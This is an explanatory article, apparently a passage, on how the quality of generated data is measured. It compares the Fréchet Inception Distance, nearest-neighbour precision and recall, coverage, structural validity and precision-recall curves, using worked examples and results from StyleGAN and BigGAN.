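# Why one number cannot describe the quality of generated data: precision, recall and structural validity used together

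## How generated data are scored: distance, precision, recall and structural validity

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new ones of the same kind, such as photographs of faces, drug-like molecules, crystal structures or paragraphs of text. Researchers evaluate such a program by comparing its output with real data and reporting the result as a score. The best-known score for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a single number that falls as the generated and real images become more alike. Other scores measure separate aspects of quality. Precision estimates how realistic the generated samples are, recall estimates how much of the variety in the real data they reproduce, and structural validity measures how many of them obey the rules of their domain.

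Researchers need scores like these because generated data have no single correct answer to be checked against. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can be tested by counting its mistakes on photographs that people have already labeled, but when a program invents a face, there is no correct face to compare it with. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) describe this lack of a unique correct output in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) makes the same point, that generative models have no "obvious" target of the kind that classification has.

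An evaluator can compare whole collections of real and generated data. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), who introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, take the aim of generative learning to be a model whose data match the observed data. In the usual notation, the real samples, or reference data, come from a distribution P, the generated data come from a distribution Q, and a perfect model would have Q equal to P. Nobody can inspect P directly, and for many models Q is just as hard to inspect. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, note that one can often draw samples from a model but not efficiently compute how probable it makes a given image. They add that this probability, the likelihood, can mislead even where it is available, since a model may have a high likelihood and poor images, or the reverse.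 In practice, the evaluator has to work from two finite sets of samples.

Suppose P is the distribution of throws of an ordinary die. Its support, the set of outcomes with non-zero probability, is the numbers one to six. If the model's distribution Q includes only ones, twos and threes, it misses half the outcomes. The model then has high fidelity (each sample is realistic) but low diversity (the samples reproduce little of the variety in the reference data). Failing to generate some kinds of real sample is called mode dropping. A model that produces the numbers one to eight with equal probability has the opposite problem, because it covers every real outcome but also produces sevens and eights.

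Images are harder to compare than dice rolls because it is not obvious when two images are close. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of shifting a picture by one pixel, which a person would not notice even though the pixel-by-pixel distance may be large. Evaluators therefore pass each image through a neural network already trained for another task, usually recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, and keep the list of numbers that one of its later layers outputs. Each list is a point in a feature space, where nearby points should represent images that people find similar. Chemists do the same with networks trained on molecules, or with fingerprints that record which fragments a molecule contains.

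FID, precision and recall all measure distances in a feature space, so the choice of network that computes the features affects all three. On handwritten digits and pictures of sound spectra, which look little like ImageNet photographs, Naeem and colleagues got more sensible evaluations from a network with random, untrained weights than from one trained on ImageNet.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

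Two distributions are the same when they agree on the averages of a rich enough family of functions. No one can check the whole family, so Heusel and colleagues compared only its two simplest members, the mean and the covariance. They treated the features as Gaussian, or following a many-dimensional bell curve, for two reasons. A mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely, and among all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which roughly means that choosing it adds the fewest further assumptions.

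The procedure is short. Run the real images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and take the output of its last pooling layer. Compute the mean and covariance of those feature vectors. Do the same for 50,000 generated images. Then compute

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the average feature vectors of the real and the generated images, and the first term is the squared distance between them. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term measures how much the two sets of feature vectors differ in spread and shape, and it is zero when the covariances are equal. With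 a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

In the original FID paper, Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by adding noise, blur, black rectangles or a swirl to pictures of celebrities, or by replacing some of the faces with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as the damage grew. The Inception Score, an older measure that does not use the real data, fluctuated, stayed flat or in the worst case fell. This is good evidence that FID registers many kinds of damage, but weaker evidence that anyone could identify the kind of damage from the score.

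FID also depends on the number of images scored. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored real ImageNet photographs as if they were generated, using statistics from the full training set of 1.2 million images as the reference. The FID was 4.13 for a random 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. All the images were real, so sample size alone changed the score, and FIDs are comparable only when the sample counts match. The experiment also shows that a subset with under one per cent of the training images can get a low FID, because its mean and covariance are already close to those of the full set.

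FID is also symmetric. Swapping P and Q in the formula doesn't change the score, so FID gives the size of the difference between two distributions but not its direction. The die that never shows a four and the die that sometimes shows a seven could get similar scores. Vashist and colleagues made this criticism in November 2026, though they still call FID arguably the most widely used measure. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which presents a single-step image generator, criticizes FID for reducing everything to one number that cannot show what a model lacks, and reports precision and recall beside it.

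### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Precision and recall measure the difference between P and Q in each direction. Precision is the probability that a sample from Q lies in the support of P. *CADMA* (2026), a proposal for a finer-grained recall score, defines recall as the probability that a real sample lies in the support of Q. Swapping P and Q therefore swaps the two values. The die that shows only one, two and three has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. The eight-numbered die has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1.

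These definitions of precision and recall ignore how often each outcome occurs. A loaded die that shows a six 95 per cent of the time, and each other face one per cent of the time, has a precision and recall of 1 against a fair die. Sajjadi and colleagues accounted for frequency by defining a curve of precision-recall pairs, but most later work reports only its two end values.

For images the support of P is unknown and has to be estimated. The standard method comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. Take N reference samples and M generated samples (they use equal numbers) and turn each into a feature vector, giving $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and $y_1, \dots, y_M$. For each reference point $x_i$, measure the distance to every other reference point and pick the k-th smallest. That distance is the radius $r_k(x_i)$,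 and it depends only on the point's own set. Where reference points crowd together the radii are small, and where they are thinly scattered the radii are large. Draw a ball of that radius around every reference point. All the balls together form the estimated support of the reference data, and precision is the share of generated points that land in at least one of them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\lVert y_j - x_i \rVert \le r_k(x_i) \text{ for some } i\right]$$

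The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum simply counts. For recall the two sets trade places. Each generated point gets a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other generated points, and recall is the share of reference points inside those balls:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\lVert x_i - y_j \rVert \le r_k(y_j) \text{ for some } j\right]$$

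The evaluator still has to choose the number of samples and k. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use 50,000 real and 50,000 generated samples, following the existing custom for FID, and k = 3. A larger k makes every ball bigger and raises both scores. In their tests with several datasets and models, k = 3 usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1. They use features from VGG-16, another image-recognition network, and report much the same behaviour with Inception-v3. Naeem and colleagues object that these values have no principled basis, which seems fair, although a rule that works in practice is still useful.

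A precision of 0.6 has no fixed meaning because the score depends on k. When Vashist and colleagues compared real ImageNet photographs with other real ones at k = 1, precision was 0.51 and recall 0.52, so a flawless generator would score about one half on that test.

A bell curve gives some probability, however tiny, to every stretch of the number line. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, point out that two bell curves therefore share the same support however far apart they are, so their exact precision is 1. The nearest-neighbour estimate falls as the curves move apart. Most people would call that the better answer, but it is no longer an estimate of precision as defined. Nearest-neighbour precision instead measures whether generated points fall near observed reference points. This works well in many cases,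 but it can also make the method fail badly, even giving perfect scores to sets that plainly differ.

### Structural validity

A validity check needs only the generated sample and a rule, whereas the measures described so far need reference data. The evaluator tests each item separately against the rule, and the score is the share that pass.

Molecules are the standard example of structural validity. Atoms of each element form a limited number of bonds (four for a neutral carbon atom), and a chemist could not make a molecule that breaks this limit. *From In Silico to In Vitro* (Osman, Bottegoni and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as the percentage of generated molecules that obey these valence rules and contain no structural errors. For models that write molecules as strings of text, *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018), a widely used set of benchmarks, also penalises strings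 with faulty syntax.

For crystals, the usual validity rule is geometric. *Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder for Periodic Material Generation* (2021) counts a structure as valid if every pair of atoms is more than 0.5 ångström apart, and describes this criterion as relatively weak. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 1.5 ångström apart, so a diamond structure compressed to half that spacing would still pass. A separate test checks whether the electric charges in the chemical formula can balance. This test can be too strict, since only 91.13 per cent of the real entries pass it in a dataset made up largely of known inorganic materials.

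Checking a generated image against a rule takes an extra step, because software must first read the image. *Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement* (2026) generates images of Sudoku grids filled with handwritten digits. A classifier reads the digit in each cell, and the image is valid only if no digit repeats in any row, column or sub-grid.

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, on 5,050 photographs of hands that each showed exactly five fingers. One network then set aside generated hands too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingers on the rest.

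Fu and colleagues found that, across different ways of running the model, FID correlated strongly (above 0.88) with the share of uncountable hands. Its correlation with the share of hands that had the wrong number of fingers was unstable and even changed sign from one dataset to another. They also built a variant that generates a mask of the hand's outline together with the photograph. In one setting, this variant cut the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers from 15.99 to 9.66 per cent, but FID worsened from 23.42 to 32.07. Someone choosing between the two models by FID would therefore have picked the one that made more finger-count errors.

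A rule check finds only the faults that somebody wrote a rule for, so a generator that returned the same correct hand 50,000 times would pass every time. Two further measures, both standard in chemistry, help guard against such failures. Uniqueness is the share of generated samples that do not duplicate one another. Novelty is the share that do not match a known sample, usually one in the training data. Osman and colleagues measure uniqueness among the valid molecules, then novelty among those that are both valid and unique. Brown and colleagues show why novelty is needed with a dummy model that returns random molecules from the training set. It scores 1.000 on validity, 0.997 on uniqueness and 0.000 on novelty.

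### A worked example with nine numbers

The scores are easiest to compare on data small enough to check by hand. In this example, the reference points are 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, and a model generates 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 5. Each sample is a single number that serves as its own feature, so a ball is an interval. We use k = 1.

Every reference point is exactly 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so every radius is 1. Together, the intervals cover −1 to 3 and 9 to 12. The generated points 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5 fall inside them and 5 falls in the gap, so precision is 3/4.

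For recall, the balls are centred on the generated points, and each radius is the distance to the nearest other generated point. The radius is 0.7 for the point 0.5, 0.3 for 1.2 and 1.5, and 3.5 for 5. The interval around 0.5 contains the reference points 0 and 1, and the interval around 5, which runs from 1.5 to 8.5, contains 2. No interval contains 10 or 11, so recall is 3/5.

To compute the Fréchet distance, we fit a Gaussian to each set, using population variances (dividing by the number of points). The reference data have mean 4.8 and standard deviation 4.71, and the generated data have mean 2.05 and standard deviation 1.74. The squared differences are 7.56 for the means and 8.80 for the standard deviations, which add up to about 16.4.

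Now suppose the domain has a rule that data must be whole numbers. Only 5 passes, so validity is 1/4. But 5 is also the only point that fails the precision test, and the three points that pass it all break the rule. Both results are correct. The rule doesn't use reference data, so validity doesn't reflect how far 5 is from anything real. Precision depends only on distance, and 1.2 is close to 1. The four points all differ from one another and from every reference point, so uniqueness and novelty both equal 1 and neither helps here.

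Deleting the stray point 5 from the generated data changes every score in the table.

| Score | With the point 5 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 16.4 | 32.3 |
| Precision | 3/4 | 1 |
| Recall | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Validity (whole numbers only) | 1/4 | 0 |

Precision behaves as one would hope, but recall drops because the big interval around 5 was the only one that covered the reference point 2. The remaining generated points have not moved, and 1.5 is still only half a unit from 2, but its interval stops at 1.8. Naeem and colleagues explain that models tend to produce many unrealistic yet varied samples, and that the balls around these samples are large, so recall counts any real data they happen to enclose as covered. Their alternative, coverage, draws the balls around the reference points instead and measures the fraction that contain at least one generated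 point. Coverage is 3/5 with or without the point 5.

The Fréchet distance nearly doubles, which may be the oddest result. The point 5 resembles nothing in the reference data, but it moved the generated mean towards the missing group at 10 and 11 and widened the spread, and the distance depends only on the mean and spread.

Precision also depends on the choice of k. With k = 2 and the point 5 back in place, the second-nearest neighbour of 10 is 2, at a distance of 8. The interval around 10 now runs from 2 to 18 and covers the whole gap, so the stray point counts as realistic and precision becomes 1.

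Adding the stray point improves three of the four scores in the table and worsens only precision. Before using any of these scores to rank two models, one needs to know which faults change that score.

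## Two image generators with the same FID and opposite faults

Sajjadi and colleagues opened their 2018 paper with two pairs of image generators. The generators in each pair had almost the same FID but produced very different pictures. All four were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Two were trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and had FIDs of 32 and 29. One drew convincing digits but left out some of the ten, while the other appeared to cover all ten but drew them badly. The other two were trained on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, and had FIDs of 65 and 62. One made reasonable faces but too many dark images, while the other made more varied faces with more visible errors.

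Anyone could tell these faults apart by looking at the samples, but there was no other way to do it, because every measure in common use returned a single number. Other researchers had already tried a form of precision and recall, but only on synthetic data, where they knew the exact shape the samples should follow.

Both models in a third pair, also trained on MNIST, had an FID of 49. Sajjadi and colleagues checked their impression of the samples by training a separate digit classifier and running it on each model's output. The classifier's labels were concentrated on a subset of the digits for the first model and spread fairly evenly for the second. Its average confidence, the probability it gave to its top answer, was 96.7 per cent for the first model and 88.6 per cent for the second. Confidence is only a rough measure of realism, but here it agrees with how the samples look.

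FIDs have fallen a long way since 2018, but near-ties still occur. In the comparison that Vashist and colleagues published in November 2026, the image models JiT-H/16 and IMM (run with eight steps) have FIDs of 1.65 and 1.69. JiT has higher nearest-neighbour precision (0.27 against 0.19) and IMM has higher recall (0.44 against 0.40). Vashist and colleagues don't accept that the models have opposite strengths, despite the resemblance to the 2018 pattern. JiT also has better coverage when they measure the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. They also point out that IMM's recall peaks at two steps, although more steps generally improve the images. The two models therefore differ in ways their FIDs don't show, but they may not have opposite faults.

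### Removing and adding classes of photograph

Trained generators have many faults at once, so it is hard to tell which one changed a score. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore used real photographs in place of generated data. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries. The test photographs from the first five classes served as the reference data. From the training photographs they built ten "generated" sets, the first containing one class, the second two, and so on up to all ten. The five-class set covers the same classes as the reference. Sets with fewer classes miss part of the reference data (mode dropping), and sets with more include classes that the reference lacks.

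They scored each set with FID and with the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary widely across the whole set:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\right]\right)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the set of probabilities the classifier assigns to the labels for one image, $p(y)$ is the average of those probabilities over all generated images, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $p(y \mid x)$ departs from $p(y)$. If the classifier is always certain and correct, and the images fall equally into n classes, the score is n. Because the formula does not use the reference data, the Inception Score generally kept rising as Sajjadi and colleagues added classes, even beyond the five in the reference data.

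FID did better. It fell until the set had five classes and rose afterwards, so both missing and surplus classes raised it. But the four-class and six-class sets had similar FIDs, so it is impossible to tell from those two numbers alone which set lacked a class and which had an extra one.

Precision and recall distinguish the two sets. If we count by class label, the four-class set should have a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5, and the six-class set a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1. In the curves that Sajjadi and colleagues computed from image features, dropping classes likewise lowered recall and adding them lowered precision. They repeated the mode-dropping test on English sentences sorted by topic, and recall again rose as they added topics. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) also objects that a one-number summary of text quality cannot distinguish between failure modes.

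### Precision at a given recall

Sajjadi and colleagues brought frequency into precision and recall by splitting each distribution into a shared part and a remainder. The model's distribution Q has precision α at recall β, relative to the real distribution P, if there are distributions μ, $\nu_P$ and $\nu_Q$ such that

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

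P and Q share the component μ. The remainder $\nu_P$ is the part of the real data that the model misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the part of the model's output that the real data do not account for. A large β means μ makes up most of P, and a large α means μ makes up most of Q.

A single pair of precision and recall values is enough when P and Q are proportional wherever they overlap. But if a model draws both cats and dogs and far too many cats, one can describe the error as a loss of precision, because the model draws surplus cats, or as a loss of recall, because it misses some of the dogs. The definition allows either description, because one can choose a different μ for each. The precision-recall curve is the outer edge of the set of pairs attainable as μ varies.

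Nobody has to search through every possible μ to draw it. For each positive number λ, the curve has a point

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega} \min\big(\lambda P(\omega),\, Q(\omega)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega} \min\big(P(\omega),\, Q(\omega)/\lambda\big)$$

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The two formulas differ only by a factor, since β(λ) = α(λ)/λ, so λ is the ratio of precision to recall at that point. When λ is very large, λP exceeds Q wherever P is above zero, and α(λ) becomes the share of Q inside the support of P. That is the maximum precision. When λ is close to zero, β(λ) becomes the share of P inside the support of Q, the maximum recall.

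At λ = 1 both formulas reduce to the sum of min(P, Q), which equals 1 − δ(P, Q). Here δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. This distance is symmetric in P and Q and determines one point on the curve.

Sykes and colleagues (2025) describe the same curve using a classifier that tries to separate real samples from generated ones. The classifier's weighted error is λ times the share of real samples it mistakes for generated, plus the share of generated samples it mistakes for real. α(λ) is the lowest weighted error that any classifier can reach. At λ = 1, it is 1 if the generated samples cannot be told apart from the data, and 0 if the model's distribution does not overlap with the data at all.

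Sums over outcomes can't be applied directly to photographs as they can to dice, because no two photographs are the same. Sajjadi and colleagues pool the real and generated images, place them in Inception feature space and group them into 20 clusters. They treat each cluster as one outcome, compute the precision-recall curve from the two histograms, then repeat the random clustering several times and average the results. This method is coarse but can detect fairly fine differences. Two of their MNIST generators drew only the digit 1, and the curve showed slightly higher recall for the generator that also drew tilted 1s.

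Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) later proved, in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, that the curve holds the same information as the Lorenz curve between two distributions, so either can be computed from the other. Economists first used Lorenz curves to show income inequality. The equivalence suggests that Sajjadi and colleagues had found something fairly natural, not just a convenient plot.

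### Three models at the same distance from the data

A small example shows how much information a single distance can leave out. Let P assign probability 1/4 to each of four outcomes, a, b, c and d.

- Model A is uniform on a and b.
- Model B is uniform on eight outcomes, the four real ones and e, f, g and h.
- Model C is uniform on a, b, e and f.

Model A produces only real outcomes but misses some of them, model B covers all of them but gets half its output wrong, and model C has both faults. All three are at total variation distance 1/2 from P. The absolute differences from P are 1/4 on each of the four real outcomes for model A, 1/8 on each of eight outcomes for model B, and 1/4 on each of c, d, e and f for model C. In each case they add up to 1, and the distance is half that sum.

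Outcomes c and d contribute nothing to model A's curve, because the model gives them zero probability. Outcomes a and b each contribute min(λ/4, 1/2), so α(λ) = min(λ/2, 1). Dividing by λ gives β(λ) = min(1/2, 1/λ). While λ is below 2, recall stays at 1/2 and precision rises with λ. Above 2, precision stays at 1 and recall falls. The curve therefore follows two sides of a rectangle that meet at precision 1 and recall 1/2. The same method gives the curves of the other two models.

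| Model | α(λ) | β(λ) | Corner (precision, recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | min(λ/2, 1) | min(1/2, 1/λ) | (1, 1/2), at λ = 2 |
| B | min(λ, 1/2) | min(1, 1/(2λ)) | (1/2, 1), at λ = 1/2 |
| C | min(λ/2, 1/2) | min(1/2, 1/(2λ)) | (1/2, 1/2), at λ = 1 |

At λ = 1 every formula in the table gives 1/2, so the three curves meet there. Total variation measures the curves only at that point, and they differ a good deal elsewhere. The rectangle under model C's curve fits inside both model A's and model B's, so model C is never better than either.

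The Inception Score does worse on this example than total variation. If the eight outcomes were image classes and the classifier never made a mistake, a perfect model would score 4. Model A would score 2, model C would also score 4, and model B would score 8 even though half of its output is wrong.

### Why two models may have no ranking

A single score puts all models in one order, with ties where scores are equal. Siry and colleagues note that precision-recall pairs have no natural order, which is why the curve keeps every pair that no other attainable pair beats on both axes. Economists call such a set a Pareto front. The same reasoning applies to comparing models. Model A is at least as good as model C on both precision and recall, so it can be ranked higher. Models A and B are each better on one axis, so further measurement will not rank them.

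A weighted score can rank the two models. Suppose each model's score is w times its maximum precision plus (1 − w) times its maximum recall. Model A, with maximum precision 1 and maximum recall 1/2, gets 1/2 + w/2. Model B, with maximum precision 1/2 and maximum recall 1, gets 1 − w/2, so model A wins exactly when w is above 1/2. A designer who wants a few usable portraits might reasonably set w high, while a researcher who needs synthetic patients to resemble a whole population would have reason to set it low.

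The MNIST pair with an FID of 49 shows the same thing with trained models. Their precision-recall curves cross at a recall of about 0.6. The narrow generator has higher precision below that level and the varied generator has higher precision above it, so which model is better depends on how much of the data it needs to cover.

When FID ranks models with opposite faults, it implicitly weights each fault by how far it moves the mean and covariance of the features. People who can release only one model have reason to use a composite score, because they have to rank the candidates. If they combine precision and recall by a stated rule, they at least choose the weights themselves.

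There is also a limit to what the ranking argument proves. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use as their overall score a squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. They compute it between P and an equal mixture of P and Q. It runs from 0 to about 0.293, and it is 0 only when P and Q are identical. Total variation has the same property, and so does the curve, which reaches precision 1 and recall 1 together only if Q = P. A proper divergence of zero therefore certifies a perfect model with one number, and precision and recall could add nothing to it. (FID is not a proper divergence in this sense, since an FID of 0 requires only that the means and covariances match.)

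Xu and colleagues argue that models of complicated data are always wrong somewhere and that enough samples will always expose the difference, so it is more useful to ask how they are wrong. On MNIST, the distance they measured between generated and real data was 0.277 for a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress images and rebuild them, and 0.135 for a GAN. The GAN is closer by this measure, but the distance doesn't show which digits it gets wrong.

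### What the two end values leave out

Some researchers report only the two end values of the precision-recall curve, maximum precision and maximum recall, because they consider these simple and sufficient in practice. Sykes and colleagues described the information this discards in 2024 and extended their criticism in 2025.

The main information lost is the proportions in which a model produces each outcome. Another model, D, has the same support as P but produces a three quarters of the time and b, c and d one time in twelve each. Its total variation distance is again 1/2, but its maximum precision and maximum recall are both 1, as they were for the loaded die. On the curve, however, precision is only 1/3 at full recall, and recall is only 1/3 at full precision. Siry and colleagues describe this as characteristic of re-weighted modes, where a model can reach full precision and full recall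 but not at the same time.

Xu and colleagues found faults of this kind in real generators. They trained a network to estimate, for each image x, the ratio r(x) of its real density p(x) to the average of p(x) and the model's density q(x). The ratio lies between 0 and 2, and is below 1 where the model produces too many images and above 1 where it produces too few. Their MNIST GAN generated every digit but too few ones and sixes.

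Their result for faces is more extreme. They took 160,000 images from DDIM, a diffusion model trained on CelebA, and judged its coverage to be good because the ratios for generated and real images spanned a similar range. Yet 159,719 of the generated images had a ratio below that of every real image, so the judgment of good coverage rests on the 281 that fell within the real images' range. The overproduced faces were mostly frontal, evenly lit portraits on simple backgrounds.

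We can't safely conclude that nearly all of DDIM's faces are wrong. The network worked from raw pixels, and Sajjadi and colleagues warned in 2018 that a classifier trained to separate real images from fake ones may succeed by finding one barely visible artifact. A better model could then look worse than a poor one.

Thin tails also inflate the end values, as they do for two bell curves set far apart. Sykes and colleagues give the example of a reference distribution of white noise and a model that returns one photograph of a dog with a trace of random noise added. Maximum precision and maximum recall are both 1, although the photograph looks nothing like white noise. Finite samples also contain few points from the tails, so the end values are the hardest points on the curve to estimate.

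The usual nearest-neighbour estimates of precision and recall can be too low. For their 2025 paper, Sykes and colleagues generated two sets of 40,000 landscapes with the same model, prompt and settings, so the true precision and recall are both 1. The estimates were 0.73 and 0.74. Coverage, the alternative that Naeem and colleagues proposed, gave 0.97 in both directions.

The two methods can even give different results for which fault is worse. Sykes and colleagues also compared images made from the prompt "blue butterfly" with a reference set made from "butterfly". One would expect the blue set to lose mainly recall, and the nearest-neighbour method showed this, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.21. Coverage gave a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.42. After looking at the pictures, Sykes and colleagues thought a loss of both precision and recall was plausible, because the blue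 butterflies in the general set mostly sat on white backgrounds and those in the blue set did not.

Sykes and colleagues estimate the whole curve from the same nearest-neighbour balls. Nearest-neighbour precision is equivalent to a classifier that labels a point "real" if it falls in any real sample's ball. Comparing how many real and generated balls contain the point, and varying the threshold, gives a family of classifiers and hence a full curve. They tested this on a mixture of four bell curves in 64 dimensions, with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0 in the reference and 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in the model. Counting each bell curve as one outcome, maximum precision is 0.6 and maximum recall is 0.8, but the overlap at λ = 1 is only 0.3. The curve built from coverage followed the true one closely, while the curve built from nearest-neighbour precision was too high and missed the re-weighting.

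Full curves are also hard to estimate. In 2,048 dimensions, the size of Inception's feature vectors, the estimated curves in the 2024 paper were much too high. The 2025 paper proves a bound on one estimator's error that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/(2+d)}$, where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. In 64 dimensions, halving that bound takes $2^{66}$ times as many samples. The bound may be pessimistic for real features, which probably vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, but a curve computed from 10,000 images may still be unreliable.

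People who compare many models want a shorter summary than a curve. Sajjadi and colleagues compared seven types of GAN and a variational autoencoder, each trained with 100 different settings. They considered summarizing each curve by its highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but rejected this because F1 weights the two equally. They used two numbers instead, F8, which weights recall heavily, and F1/8, which weights precision heavily. On pictures of clothing, the autoencoders generally had lower precision or higher recall than the GANs, which matched the autoencoders' reputation for blurry but varied output.

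Sykes and colleagues discuss other summaries, including the area under the curve and the "median", which is the point where the curve meets a line from the origin that cuts that area in half. The four example models show what information each summary preserves.

| Model | Total variation | Maximum precision, recall | Area under curve | F1/8, F8 | Median precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
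| A: half the outcomes, no errors | 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98, 0.50 | 1, 0.5 |
| B: all outcomes, half errors | 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.98 | 0.5, 1 |
| C: half the outcomes, half errors | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| D: all outcomes, wrong proportions | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The area under the trade-off curve ranks model C last but cannot distinguish A from B. MAUVE, a widely used score for generated text, is also an area under a trade-off curve, so a narrow model and an error-prone one can tie on it too. The F-scores distinguish A from B but rate model D as nearly perfect, because each depends on a single point near one end of the curve. The median reflects D's wrong proportions but gives D the same two numbers as model C, which never produces c or d and produces e or f half the time.

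## Trading diversity for fidelity: truncation in image models and instruction tuning in language models

Most generators have a setting that users can change when drawing samples to make the output more realistic but less varied, or the reverse, without changing the network. This setting is called truncation in GANs, guidance strength in diffusion models and temperature in language models. Because precision and recall change with the setting, any score describes the generator at one setting only. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, has a similar effect but changes the network.

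### Truncation in StyleGAN and BigGAN

A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image. Lists close to the average generally give typical, well-formed images, while lists far from it give more unusual images and more failures. Truncation moves every list closer to the average. In StyleGAN, a face generator developed at NVIDIA, the rule is

$$v' = \bar{v} + \psi\,(v - \bar{v})$$

where $v$ is the vector that controls the image and $\bar{v}$ is its average. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, at ψ = 0.5 every vector lies half as far from the average, and at ψ = 0 the generator makes practically the same face every time.

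Kynkäänniemi and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers who reported optimising FID almost always illustrated their papers with images from a truncated model, often one with a worse FID, so the scores and pictures in one paper could come from different settings. To measure the trade-off between diversity and fidelity, they swept ψ from 0 to 1 on a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a set of portrait photographs, with their usual k = 3 and features from a late layer of VGG-16. Earlier layers worked considerably worse, presumably because their features depend on exactly where things are in the picture, and two photographs rarely match that closely.

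Precision was high at full truncation (ψ = 0) and fell as ψ increased, while recall rose from zero. Recall was zero at first because the generated images were nearly identical and lay very close together in feature space, so their nearest-neighbour balls were too small to contain any real image.

FID generally gets worse under strong truncation, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose truncation shrinks the features exactly as it shrinks the inputs and leaves their mean alone. Then $\Sigma_Q = \psi^2 \Sigma_P$, and the formula for FID reduces to

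$$\mathrm{FID} = (1-\psi)^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P)$$

At ψ = 0.5 the FID is a quarter of the total variance of the real features, however good the images look. Real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but it is a useful rough guide to the results.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of StyleGAN with different amounts of truncation and training. Version A, heavily truncated, made excellent faces that all looked alike, and its FID was 91.7. Version B had more variety and slightly worse faces, with an FID of 16.9. Version C, which its developers had tuned for FID, reached 4.5 although some of its faces were distorted. Version D kept the variety, but nearly all its faces were broken, and its FID was 16.7. Versions B and D have almost the same FID, but D had much lower nearest-neighbour precision, and it is hard to think of a use for which anyone would choose it.

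The older clustering method of Sajjadi and colleagues did badly on the same test, rating B, C and D as essentially perfect and giving the lowest precision to A, the version with the best faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that truncation packs so many generated images into a small region that some clusters there contain no real images, so good images count as errors.

They then tested BigGAN, which generates images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, on four easy classes and four difficult ones, varying ψ from 0.3 to 1. Precision was high for easy classes such as lemons and broccoli, and clearly lower for difficult ones such as trumpets and park benches. But recall for lemons and broccoli was very low, so the generator was missing much of their variety. Without truncation, their FIDs were still good, at 46.4 and 40.2, while the four difficult classes had higher recall but FIDs from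 49.2 to 100.4.

The simplified formula accounts for this too. Photographs of lemons resemble one another, so their total feature variance is small, and a generator can miss much of it without raising the FID greatly. (These FIDs look high partly because each class has only about 1,300 training images, so they shouldn't be compared with scores for the whole dataset.)

### Six ways of training StyleGAN

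Training choices can also shift this balance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained six configurations of StyleGAN on FFHQ and recorded the best FID for each.

| Configuration | Best FID | Precision and recall against the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| A: standard | 4.43 | (baseline) |
| B: without the layer that encourages variation | 8.58 | higher precision, lower recall |
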